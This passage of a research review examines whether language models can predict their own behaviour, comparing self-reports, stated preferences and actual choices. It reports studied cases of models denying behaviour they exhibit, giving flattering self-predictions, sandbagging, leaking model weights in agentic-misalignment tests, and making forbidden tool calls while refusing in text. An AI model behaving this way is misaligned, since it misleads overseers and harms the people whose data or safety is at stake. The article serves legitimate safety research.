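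Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates depend partly on chance. Suppose a model answers all 20 questions in a subject correctly and has a 30% chance of caving in on each. It will abandon six answers on average, but it could easily abandon four or eight. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach. They simulate pairs of repeat measurements, calculate the correlation between them, and take its square root, because both measurements contain noise whereas a perfect prediction would contain none. If repeat measurements correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9. They drop any case in which repeat measurements correlate at less than 0.5, since the noise would then outweigh the signal.

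Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give in to the user in particular subjects. Its answer was 0% for every subject, so its self-reports contained no information about where it was more likely to give in. It gave the same answer about a capable AI assistant in general. When the researchers showed it the exact questions and had it predict its behaviour on each, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The average rates at which the other models gave in on the same test correlated with Llama's behaviour at 0.37, so testing other models was a better way to find out where Llama gives in than asking Llama.

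Most of the other results follow the same pattern. The table shows the average correlations in *Strangers to Themselves* across models and evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Self-report from a description | 0.04 |
| Generic-agent question from a description | 0.16 |
| Model shown its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
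| A separate model shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| Item-informed self-prediction | 0.24 |
| Generic-agent question with the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' item-informed predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Showing a model the exact items clearly helps, but it helps just as much when the question is about AI agents in general. The difference between item-informed self-prediction and the matching generic-agent question was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03). Models also predicted no better from their own records than from another model's. Item-informed predictions correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the other models. If the predictions drew on private self-knowledge, they should fit the model's own behaviour much better than that of other models.

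If all models behave alike, a model that knows itself perfectly will give the same answers as one that only knows AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the variation in a model's rates is specific to that model. They use the formula 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the other models account for about 44% of the variation that can be measured reliably, and the other 56% is specific to the model. The estimated share was only about 4% for factual knowledge, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, so that test can hardly distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge of AI agents. The share was about 97% in the airline policy test, where self-knowledge could have helped much more, but item-informed self-prediction reached only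 0.11.

That low score has another possible explanation. On the agentic evaluations, the model saw only the opening state of each run, so it had to predict what the customer would say later and how the tools would respond, as well as its own behaviour. The evidence against self-knowledge is therefore strongest in the five tests with short exchanges, where the model saw everything that defined a condition.

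The models may also have a little self-knowledge. Item-informed self-prediction added slightly to what other models' behaviour could predict (a partial correlation of 0.12), mainly on demographic bias and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this could reflect a better general understanding of the test items rather than self-knowledge.

### The flattering shift

Models consistently predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower when answering from a description and 9 points lower when shown the exact items. They rated themselves higher than a generic agent on factual knowledge, so they were not just giving low numbers whenever a question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves somewhat less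 weight than the claims they fixed in advance.

The shift may arise partly because models interpret the two questions differently. They tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give 0% when asked what they would do, but they estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question, the share of answers that were exactly 0 fell from 72% to 49%. Asking "in how many out of 100 situations" is evidently not enough to make models give a prediction instead of something closer to a promise.

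Asking the model about a generic agent instead of itself reduces this bias without losing accuracy. But the two sets of answers often ranked the conditions differently, so the generic answers are not simply the self-reports with the bias removed.

Other ways of getting around the denial mostly failed. One method, borrowed from surveys on embarrassing subjects, asked the model only *how many* behaviours on a list it would engage in, not which ones. The resulting estimates did not correlate with its behaviour. Using slang and a reassurance that models do this all the time produced informative answers from one model on PropensityBench, but not from the others. Describing the behaviour more explicitly could make a model more likely to deny it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would take the extra points for a wrong answer 75% of the time, on average, but its prediction fell to 0% when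 the question spelled out that this was what it would be doing.

In the agentic misalignment test, the opening state included the full instructions and all the emails, so the models could see the dilemma. They still predicted rates of harmful action at or near 0%, but the measured rate reached 85% in the scenarios where someone could die. Blandfort and Pawar cannot fully tell whether the models in such cases did not know what they would do or misreported it.

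### Larger models and substitute scenarios

More capable models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a confidence interval (−0.12 to +0.17) too wide to rule out a modest improvement. The frontier models' item-informed predictions also scored slightly higher (0.36 against 0.32), but they matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as the frontier models' own, so any improvement was in predicting how AI assistants behave in general. The study used only low-effort reasoning, and some frontier models never misbehaved on certain agentic tests, which left no variation to predict.

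Blandfort and Pawar also tried predicting behaviour by observing the models in substitute situations. A separate model turned the description of each condition into 25 short scenarios, and the model under test went through each one twice. This method took the most computation, but its average correlation was only 0.14. The exception was the agentic misalignment evaluation, where it reached 0.56, better than any other method.

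The substitutes did not work better on average when their writer could see the original test items (0.11), and on agentic misalignment the correlation fell to 0.27. The scenarios written from the originals copied the email inbox faithfully but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave, while those written from the bare description presented the decision directly. Observing a model is therefore not necessarily a better guide than asking it, because a simulation can look just like the real situation and still leave out whatever makes the model act badly there.

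### Predicting success

A model can also be wrong about what it is able to do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models showed signs of improvement.

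In a second experiment, the models had to act on their estimates. Each was offered nine work contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. A contract with probability p of success has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars, so a model that isn't risk-seeking should accept only if p is above one half. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

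The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and made considerably more money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts and roughly broke even. All the models remained overconfident, even after repeated failures.

The models' decisions were still consistent with the probabilities they stated, so their stated confidence predicted whether they would accept a contract much better than whether they would succeed. This consistency supports asking models what they would do, and some studies likewise report that stated preferences predict certain choices. In this test, however, each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same session, so it may just have been staying consistent with what it had already said.

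In the third experiment, models worked on longer programming tasks with up to 70 tool calls and gave a new estimate after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. Models that wrote out their reasoning did no better than those that did not. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found systematic overconfidence in every model it tested on multi-step tasks.

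A model that is overconfident about its success may still know its own tendencies. Whether a program works depends on the task as well as the model, so a model could predict exactly what code it will write and still be wrong about whether that code will run.

### How the positive and negative results fit together

The studies with encouraging results and those with disappointing ones asked models to predict different things. Binder and colleagues asked about one short answer to one prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how the rate of a behaviour varies from one situation to another. To test whether the first ability leads to the second, Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models. The training again improved predictions of single answers, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B. But the correlation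 between the models' self-reported rates and their behaviour rose only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation. When a network processes a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. The rate of a behaviour across many situations is not present in the same way. For example, when the sales-report agent reads tonight's files, its network may well compute whether it will use the password tonight, but no single run computes how many nights out of a thousand it would do so.

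They offer this as a hypothesis, but one of their own results doesn't fit it well. In item-informed self-prediction, the model considers one item at a time and the researchers average its predictions. If training in single-answer prediction had taught models to tell what they were about to answer, it should have helped here, but Llama's score only rose from 0.45 to 0.50 and Qwen's from 0.23 to 0.24. Perhaps the skill is limited to simple properties of very short answers, as the failures Binder and colleagues found with reviews and sycophancy suggest. Blandfort and Pawar propose looking inside an open model for information about its own rates, which would show whether the model lacks the information or has it but fails to report it.

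The studies of trained-in habits compare different versions of a model instead of different situations. A self-rating gives one number for the whole model, and fine-tuning had changed the models' behaviour drastically. Suppose a developer accidentally trains the sales-report agent to use any password it finds. The agent might correctly say that it has become careless with credentials, yet be unable to predict whether it is more likely to log in when the report is urgent or when the database team is away. Self-ratings could therefore help a developer notice that training has gone wrong, provided she does not treat a good rating as evidence of success.

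Models can be trained to predict their own rates of behaviour, but the training can also change those rates. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often they answered "yes" to various kinds of questions. The tuned models were far better at predicting their bias towards "yes", which is how much more often they affirm a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". For Gemma-4-31B, the correlation between predicted and measured bias rose from 0.76 to 0.95. The training also changed the bias itself, very little in Gemma but considerably in Llama, so Llama's predictions partly described the model as it was before training. A developer would have to measure the behaviour again after each round of training, and perhaps retrain the model on the new measurements, until predictions and behaviour agreed. The improvement also did not carry over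 consistently to other kinds of behaviour.

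## Stated preferences compared with later choices

A model can rank charities by how much good they do without predicting any particular act of its own. But if such a ranking guides the model's conduct, it should affect what the model recommends, what it refuses to do and perhaps how hard it works. An evaluator who knew a model's preferences could then predict how it would behave in situations that nobody had thought to ask about. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in choices that have consequences for them. Researchers now use both terms for language models. Several recent studies find that models' stated preferences are orderly, but the studies differ on what else those preferences predict.

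### Advice, refusals and task performance

The most direct test is *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), by Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They were concerned about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Earlier studies had mostly told models to underperform, but a model would sandbag without being told to only if its preferences affected its behaviour. Slama and colleagues therefore measured models' preferences and then checked whether they affected behaviour, without telling the models to act on them.

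The researchers tested five frontier models from two companies, using 72 potential donation recipients. They do not name the models or say what kind of recipients these were. For each of the 2,556 pairs, they asked each model five times which recipient had the more positive impact on the world, then converted the answers into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, so the preferences depended little on the method.

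In separate sessions, a simulated user who had won the lottery asked the models which of two recipients should get $1,000. The models' advice closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These figures are less impressive than they look because the questions are so similar. Deciding which recipient does the most good takes nearly the same judgement as deciding which one deserves a gift, and the second donation prompt included an instruction to give larger sums to "more useful" recipients. The result shows that a model's judgement stays consistent when the session and wording change. That is still useful to know about a chatbot, since much of what it does is give advice.

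Refusals are stronger evidence, because the models had not been asked when they would refuse. Slama and colleagues repeated each donation question until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when choosing between recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). The three models from one company called the choice a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals about the best-liked quarter of recipients, but in only 51–61% of those about the least-liked quarter. Appeals to neutrality rose from 1–2% to 27–30%. A user who reads that the model must stay neutral cannot tell that it would have answered more readily about a different pair.

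The results for task performance were mixed. The simulated user now asked for help with a yes-or-no question about a short passage, taken from a reading test called BoolQ, and promised to donate the prize for a correct answer to a named recipient. Two models answered slightly more accurately for recipients they preferred. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Two other models showed no significant relationship. The fifth tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, but this result met the threshold Slama and colleagues had set in advance only on the smaller of two question sets. That model also refused more often when the donation would go to a recipient it preferred.

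Finally, Slama and colleagues gave the models a scaffold with a command line, Python and web search, and set them 53 general assistant tasks and 16 easy hacking puzzles. Each task would supposedly benefit one of the model's five most preferred or five least preferred recipients. No model did significantly better for the recipients it preferred, which is evidence against a large effect, but Slama and colleagues acknowledge that the test could have missed small ones. Each model made 400 attempts at the puzzles for each group of recipients. If a model solved about 80% of them, its success rates for the two groups could differ by four or five percentage points by chance alone, enough to hide a difference as small as the one on BoolQ.

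Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may suppress preferences whenever a user needs something done, so they could reappear in a model with less of that training. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text, strong enough to affect how a model ranks options but not how it behaves. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also did not test for strategic underperformance, because they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

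### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Extra effort can make little difference on a yes-or-no reading test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used tasks where it could improve the result: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They first had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a given nationality. They used these choices to fit a number, called a utility, for each outcome. The larger the difference between two outcomes' utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the outcome with the higher one. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

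Each model then wrote the same piece twice for an imaginary competition. The prompts differed only in whether a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking if the piece won. Zhou and Ackerman measured effort by the quality of the result. Three other models judged which text was better by majority vote, comparing the two in both orders without seeing the sponsor's promise.

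Writing for the preferred outcome made no detectable difference to how often a text won. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, and larger differences in utility did not increase the win rate.

A null result like this could mean that the judges were too insensitive to notice a difference or that the sponsor didn't affect the models' writing. Zhou and Ackerman tested both possibilities. When they added an appeal for maximum effort to one of two otherwise identical prompts, the text written with the appeal won 76.8% of the time. When they called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled", its text won 61.2% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, the texts won only 40.5%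 of the time against texts written with no outcome attached, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. So the judges could detect better work, and a promised outcome could affect it. The models were also capable of writing better, because the texts written for preferred outcomes were no better than those from the ordinary prompt, which the texts written with the appeal for effort had easily beaten.

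Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned, such as valuing some nationalities above others, are not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that such preferences do not make these models write better. An agent sorting applications for aid could act on a ranking of nationalities by deciding whom to serve first, with no extra effort. The advice and refusals that Slama and colleagues recorded are closer to that kind of decision.

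Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do each of many tasks, on a scale up to 100. Coding tasks scored high and counting to a billion scored low. In separate sessions, the models had to pick one of two tasks and do it. The higher a model had rated one task over the other, the more likely it was to pick it. When a model picked the same task both times it was given a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. Ratings also had a correlation of 0.33 with the quality of the work, as judged by another model.

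Ackerman told a reader who cited this study that his own experiment differed in keeping the task the same while varying only the outcome, and in using preferences from paired choices, which other researchers had taken as signs of human-like values. He added that a model reporting how much it would like to do a task may be predicting how well it would do it. This is a reasonable objection to the correlation between ratings and quality. No model can finish counting to a billion, so the task's difficulty could explain both a low rating and a poor result. The objection is weaker against the finding that ratings predicted what the models chose.

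Nahum and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to Ackerman's, in which they kept the task the same and put a short message in front of it. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the models' reported motivation but did not consistently improve their work. Messages calling the task futile or meaningless lowered both. This largely agrees with Zhou and Ackerman, who also found it easier to make the work worse with a harmful outcome than to make it better with an attractive one. (Threatening to take money away did work better than offering it, in four of the five models.)

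Another weakness of the choice test by Nahum and colleagues is that it did not show whether a model would go through with its choice. The results section describes the models as completing the chosen task, but according to the methods section, the researchers stopped each response just after the choice and tested performance separately. The models had no way of knowing this, so it should not have affected what they picked.

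### How the answer options create or hide a gap

Many studies report a gap between what models value in the abstract and what they choose in concrete cases. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* that the size of this gap depends heavily on which answers the models are allowed to give. To measure stated preferences, they asked 24 models which of two conflicting values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority. To measure "revealed" preferences, they gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas, each with two possible actions supported by different values. They ranked 16 values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

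When the abstract questions and the dilemmas each offered only two options, the correlation varied widely between models. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose markedly across models, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 in Llama 3.1 405B. When they also allowed those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

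An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers as follows about four pairs of values.

| Values in conflict | Abstract question, forced | Abstract question, "depends" allowed | Dilemma, forced | Dilemma, "depends" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness or creativity | Truthfulness | Truthfulness | Truthfulness | Truthfulness |
| Privacy or care | Privacy | Depends | Care | Depends |
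| Justice or adaptability | Justice | Depends | Adaptability | Depends |
| Protection or respect | Protection | Protection | Protection | Depends |

If the researcher forces the model to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, its answers match on two of the four pairs of values, so its choices seem to contradict its stated preferences half the time. But the model has no settled preference between privacy and care, or between justice and adaptability, so forcing a choice created those two mismatches. If the researcher allows "depends" in the abstract questions and drops those two pairs, the remaining answers match perfectly. Forcing a choice can also hide a mismatch. The model chooses protection over respect in the abstract but is undecided in the dilemma, and the forced answers make it look consistent. If the researcher allows "depends" in both settings, only truthfulness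 versus creativity is left to compare, and one pair is far too few to rank a set of values.

Something similar happened in the real data. Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers to the abstract questions were "equal" or "depends", and some models gave almost only those answers in the dilemmas. Rankings built from the few remaining choices are mostly noise, so a correlation near zero does not show that a model acts against its values.

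Mahajan and colleagues regard the higher correlation as a sign that the abstract questions now captured only strong preferences. That is plausible, but counting only strong preferences also makes the test easier, because weak ones are less likely to match the model's choices in the dilemmas. The dilemmas are also still forced choices, so an undecided model cannot ask for more information or leave the decision to someone else.

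The researchers also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This rarely brought a model's choices closer to its stated values, and it consistently moved the Claude models' choices further from theirs.

Forcing models to choose does not always produce a gap between their stated preferences and later choices. Slama and colleagues also pushed the models to answer by starting the reply for them or telling them how to start it, and still found correlations above 0.9 between preferences and donation advice. How similar the two questions are probably matters as much as the answer options.

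In the dilemmas, as in much earlier work, the model only writes down what it would do. The Words and Deeds Consistency Test, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, has the same limitation. According to Zhou and Ackerman, it found that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it. However, its "deeds" are also written answers, so it compares answers to two kinds of hypothetical question.

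### Choosing a task and having to do it

A model's choice reveals more about its preferences if the model then has to do what it chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had twenty models from ten companies choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models picked the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger for models with greater general ability.

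In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. Wang and colleagues made the others by letting models generate text freely, then working backwards to questions that would elicit similar texts. Nearly every model favored this second group most, which Wang and colleagues describe as a preference for "leisure". The quality of the writing may partly explain this, since the models also preferred well-written questions and these were the only ones in the comparison not written by people.

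The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The effect was 310 Elo points, where a difference of D points means that a model picks the favoured option with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). With everything else equal, a model would choose the other question about 86% of the time. The main experiments do not show whether models would report this preference when asked, because they include no matching set of stated preferences. To find out, a researcher could show the models the same pairs, ask only which question they would rather answer, and compare the results with the choices they made when they had to write the answer.

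Wang and colleagues also used tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations. Models tended to prefer professional and technical work to real estate and retail. To save money, the researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens, but the models did not know this. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluation awareness is less of a problem here than in most safety tests, because a choice between two ordinary jobs has no obviously right answer.

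In their design, the models could not say that they had no preference, which is the drawback Mahajan and colleagues identified. Some models seem to have relied on the order of the options instead. On the question pairs, six of the twenty models favoured one position so strongly that they would pick it at least 76% of the time when the two questions were equally attractive. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias and removed it from the preference scores.

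Choices that depend on other agents are even harder to predict from preferences. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 personas, such as one that cares about the environment, and measured the resulting preferences with 15 standard tests from behavioural economics and related fields. The models then used the same personas to play three games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, such as one where players draw on a shared resource that can run out. The measured preferences did not consistently predict how the models played, but a statistical model fitted to their play in one game helped predict their play in the others.

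The measured preferences could be accurate even though the tests failed. Abels and colleagues point out that a player who cares about the environment may still take too much from a shared resource because it expects its partner to do so or fails to plan ahead. To predict what an agent will do, an evaluator needs to know what it prefers, what it expects from others, and how far ahead it plans.

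## The same situation posed as a question and as a tool task

A model's stated preferences may differ from its later choices only because the two tests put it in different situations. Researchers can rule this out by keeping the situation the same and changing only how the model has to respond. Jaipersaud and Creager did this with elicitation protocols ranging from a one-letter answer to a simulated mailbox. Their results show how far the measured rate of harm can change while the dilemma stays the same. The study tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024 that is far weaker than the agents companies deploy now, so the results don't show how often a current model would do harm.

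### A goal that only a harm can save

In every test, the model has a goal that it can achieve only by doing something harmful. Jaipersaud and Creager wrote 14 goals, from finishing a weekly report on time to preventing a hundred deaths. They also wrote 18 harms, from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm gives 252 conflicts. In one, the goal is to avoid ten minutes offline, which the model can do only by sending the company's proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider.

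In the simplest version, the model reads the goal, the harm and two options, and answers with one letter. As before, d is the difference between the two letters' scores, and is positive when the model favours the harmful option.

They also had the model compare goals with goals (which loss would be worse?) and harms with harms (which act would be worse?). From these answers they gave each goal an importance G and each harm a severity H, and tried to predict d with a simple sum:

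d ≈ a + b·G − c·H

The formula accounted for 56% of the variation among conflicts that were not used to fit it. Importance alone accounted for 23% and severity alone for 30%. Letting the effect of a goal's importance depend on the harm paired with it raised the total only to 59%. So a more important goal pushed the model towards harm by roughly the same amount whether the harm was a leaked schedule or a death. These results are a point in favour of asking, because the comparisons predicted more than half of the variation in how the model resolved these conflicts, even though none of them had paired a goal with a harm. However, the choices they predicted were also one-letter answers.

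### From a letter to an action

To connect the letter to an action, Jaipersaud and Creager used two stages. The model first answers with a letter, which stays in the conversation. It then has to call one of two tools, one that carries out the harm and one that declines it. Let w be the probability that the model picks the harmful letter, q₁ the probability that it calls the harmful tool after that letter, and q₀ the probability that it calls the harmful tool even after picking refusal. A harmful action can come about in either way, so

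harmful-action rate = (1 − w)·q₀ + w·q₁ = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀)·w

The researchers did not wait for the model to pick each letter. They wrote each one into the transcript as if the model had chosen it, and recorded the next tool call. After the harmful letter, the model called the harmful tool in 2,483 of 2,520 responses. After the refusal letter, it did so in 71 of 2,520. Adjusted for wording and order, q₁ is 0.981 and q₀ is 0.034, which gives

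harmful-action rate ≈ 0.034 + 0.947w

The formula predicts harmful actions in about 13% of runs if the model picks the harmful letter 10% of the time, and in about 89% if it picks that letter 90% of the time. Letting q₀ and q₁ vary by conflict hardly improved the predictions. In the conflict about model weights, the model picked the harmful letter in 24 of 30 runs, and its tool call matched the letter in all 30.

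Jaipersaud and Creager conclude that, in this protocol, a preference read from a single token carries over to a longer response, but their design supports a narrower claim. In 62 of the 252 conflicts, the model almost never acted harmfully when it picked its own letter, yet it nearly always followed an inserted harmful letter. There were only 37 exceptions in the whole experiment. A letter inserted by the researchers doesn't reflect the model's preference, so the result mostly shows that the model acts in line with whatever answer is in the transcript. If w fixes how often each letter appears and the model nearly always follows the letter, the action rate must track w.

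The work contracts used by Barkan and colleagues had the same weakness. A harder test would ask for the letter in one session and offer the tools in another. The protocol was also very constrained. The model had two tools whose effects were spelled out, had nothing to look up, and was told that it was in a fictional, disconnected sandbox.

### Adding a story, then a tool

Jaipersaud and Creager wrote short scenarios for 94 of the conflicts, which cover all 18 harms. Each scenario contains every relevant fact. In the one about model weights, an accreditation panel is about to take the system offline. With a copy of the weights, the panel could confirm which model the company is running and drop the matter, but no outside reviewer is authorised to receive them.

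With the story added and the answer still a single letter, the model moved strongly towards refusal. The fitted line was

d(with story) = −7.53 + 1.10·d(bare)

A conflict with a bare score of 3, which means a 95% chance of the harmful letter, drops to −4.23, or about 1%, with the story added. Even a bare score of 7, which is near-certain harm, drops to 0.17, or roughly an even chance. The ranking of the conflicts partly held, with a rank correlation of 0.69, so an evaluator could use the bare question to pick out the riskier conflicts, but not to estimate how often the model would choose harm. The question also changed, from which outcome the model would prefer to what it would do next, so some of the shift may come from the difference between preferring and acting.

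The researchers then kept the story and changed the form of the reply. In the free-text version, the model describes its next action in a sentence. In the tool version, it makes one call from a list of five tools. A judge model again sorts the replies into harmful (R), refusing (C) and neither (O). Writing L for the share of each, the harmful-action rate is the share of replies that resolve the conflict times the harmful share of those:

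L_R = (L_R + L_C) × L_R / (L_R + L_C)

The table gives both factors for the 94 conflicts and the results of the mailbox tests. The last two columns are differences between the other columns.

| Form of the test | Resolved | Harmful share of resolved | Harmful overall | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, one letter | 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Story, free text | 91.7% | 52.1% | 47.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
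| Story, one tool call | 86.9% | 84.9% | 73.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Mailbox, messages open, harm named | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 23.2% |
| Mailbox, messages open | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% | 33.1% | 41.5% |
| Mailbox, messages closed | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% | 13.0% | 84.2% |

Moving from free text to a tool call raised the harmful rate from 47.8% to 73.8%. Slightly fewer replies resolved the conflict, so the whole increase came from the drop in refusals, which fell from 44% of replies to 13%.

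The example prompts differ in more than whether the model responds in text or through tools, so the results may not mean that tool calls bypass whatever makes the model refuse in words. Only the free-text prompt explicitly invited the model to refuse or escalate. With the tool prompt, the model had to refuse by setting a status field in a tool for finishing the task, while the other four tools all carried out actions. The tool prompt also listed ready-made identifiers for the outside recipient and the weights file, and included a technical note that an attempt at the "target-harm" would count whether or not the call worked.

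The options in the one-letter version name the harm bluntly. In the weights conflict, the harmful option was to transfer proprietary weights "to an unauthorized outside party", and the model gave that letter a probability below 0.1% in all ten versions of the prompt. When it could respond to the same story in its own words, it chose the harm ten times out of ten. One of its replies was to send "the Orion checkpoint bundle" to the panel's evidence mailbox, which sounds like routine paperwork. All ten tool calls did the same. The model may have rejected the blunt description rather than the act itself. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reacted similarly to explicit wording in *Strangers to Themselves*.

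### When the agent has to find the conflict

The last three forms put the model in a simulated mailbox based on the well-known blackmail tests. Of the eight messages, four to six contain the facts that create the conflict, one or two describe a harmless task, and the rest are notices about things like parking. In the most explicit version, all the messages are open and a note describes the harmful action as the only way to save the goal. The next version leaves out the note. In the last version, the messages are closed, and the model has to list, search and read them itself. Each version had 1,880 runs.

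The harmful rate fell from 45.3% to 25.4% to 2.8%. The last figure is weak evidence of restraint, because the model refused in only about 245 of the 1,880 runs with a closed mailbox. It did the harm in about 53, and in about 1,580 it neither did the harm nor refused. In one run of the weights conflict, for example, it listed the inbox, opened a single message about routine documentation checks, and reported that no action was needed. Only 15 runs reached the limit of 16 tool calls, so the model nearly always stopped on its own.

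Leaving out the note had a similar effect. The refusal rate barely changed (31.5% with the note, 33.1% without it), and most of the runs that were no longer harmful did not end in refusal either.

The harmful share of resolved runs fell as well, from 43.4% with open messages to 17.6% with closed ones. The two percentages come from different mixtures of conflicts, because in 25 of the 94 conflicts no run with a closed mailbox reached a resolution. The fall could reflect that difference, or the model could be more careful when it has found the facts itself. When Jaipersaud and Creager treated their goals and harms as a sample from many possible ones, the uncertainty interval included zero for the fall in the harmful share but not for the fall in resolved runs.

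The label "neither" covers a model that never noticed the problem, one that noticed it and passed it to a person, and one that did the harmless task. The last two may be what a developer wants. The judge's labels are also imperfect. One researcher labelled 30 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 25, including all ten from the closed mailbox but only six of ten from the version with open messages and no note.

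The rate fell from 73.8% with the single tool call to 45.3% with the most explicit mailbox, but the mailbox also gave the model a new system prompt, eight messages instead of one story, several turns and an explicit instruction on how to decline. These figures don't show which of those changes lowered the rate.

### A refusal in the text and a forbidden call in the log

The experiments so far used separate trials for the question and the task. A model can also produce text and tool calls in the same run, and the two may not match. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often this happens. (It is a different work from Mahajan and colleagues' similarly titled paper on stated and revealed values.) The benchmark places six models in mock jobs in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. In each job, the model has four or five tools,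 and a user tries to get data such as patient records or production passwords. Some users claim to be a senior official or invent an emergency, while others simply ask.

Each field has seven such scenarios and two legitimate requests as controls. Cartagena and Teixeira ran all nine with six models, three system prompts, two wordings of the task, three levels of monitoring and three repetitions. That comes to 17,496 planned runs, of which 17,420 produced usable data. Of these, 3,887 were controls, so the findings about forbidden requests come from the other 13,533.

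One program checked whether the model had attempted a forbidden tool call, and another searched its final message for refusal phrases. A run counted as a "GAP" case if the model attempted a forbidden call but its final message contained a refusal and no private data.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the tool call as simultaneous, but they scored only the message that follows all the tool calls. A model might query the patient database, see the result and then decline to pass it on. That is still a violation if the query itself was forbidden, and they rightly point out that a query reaches the data source whatever the model does with the result. But it is a different failure from announcing a refusal while carrying out the request.

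The system prompt had a large effect. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help. A safety version also told it to check whether an action was authorised and to explain any refusal instead of calling tools. A third version urged it to call tools first and use all of them. The table shows the share of runs with no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt urging tool use |
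|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
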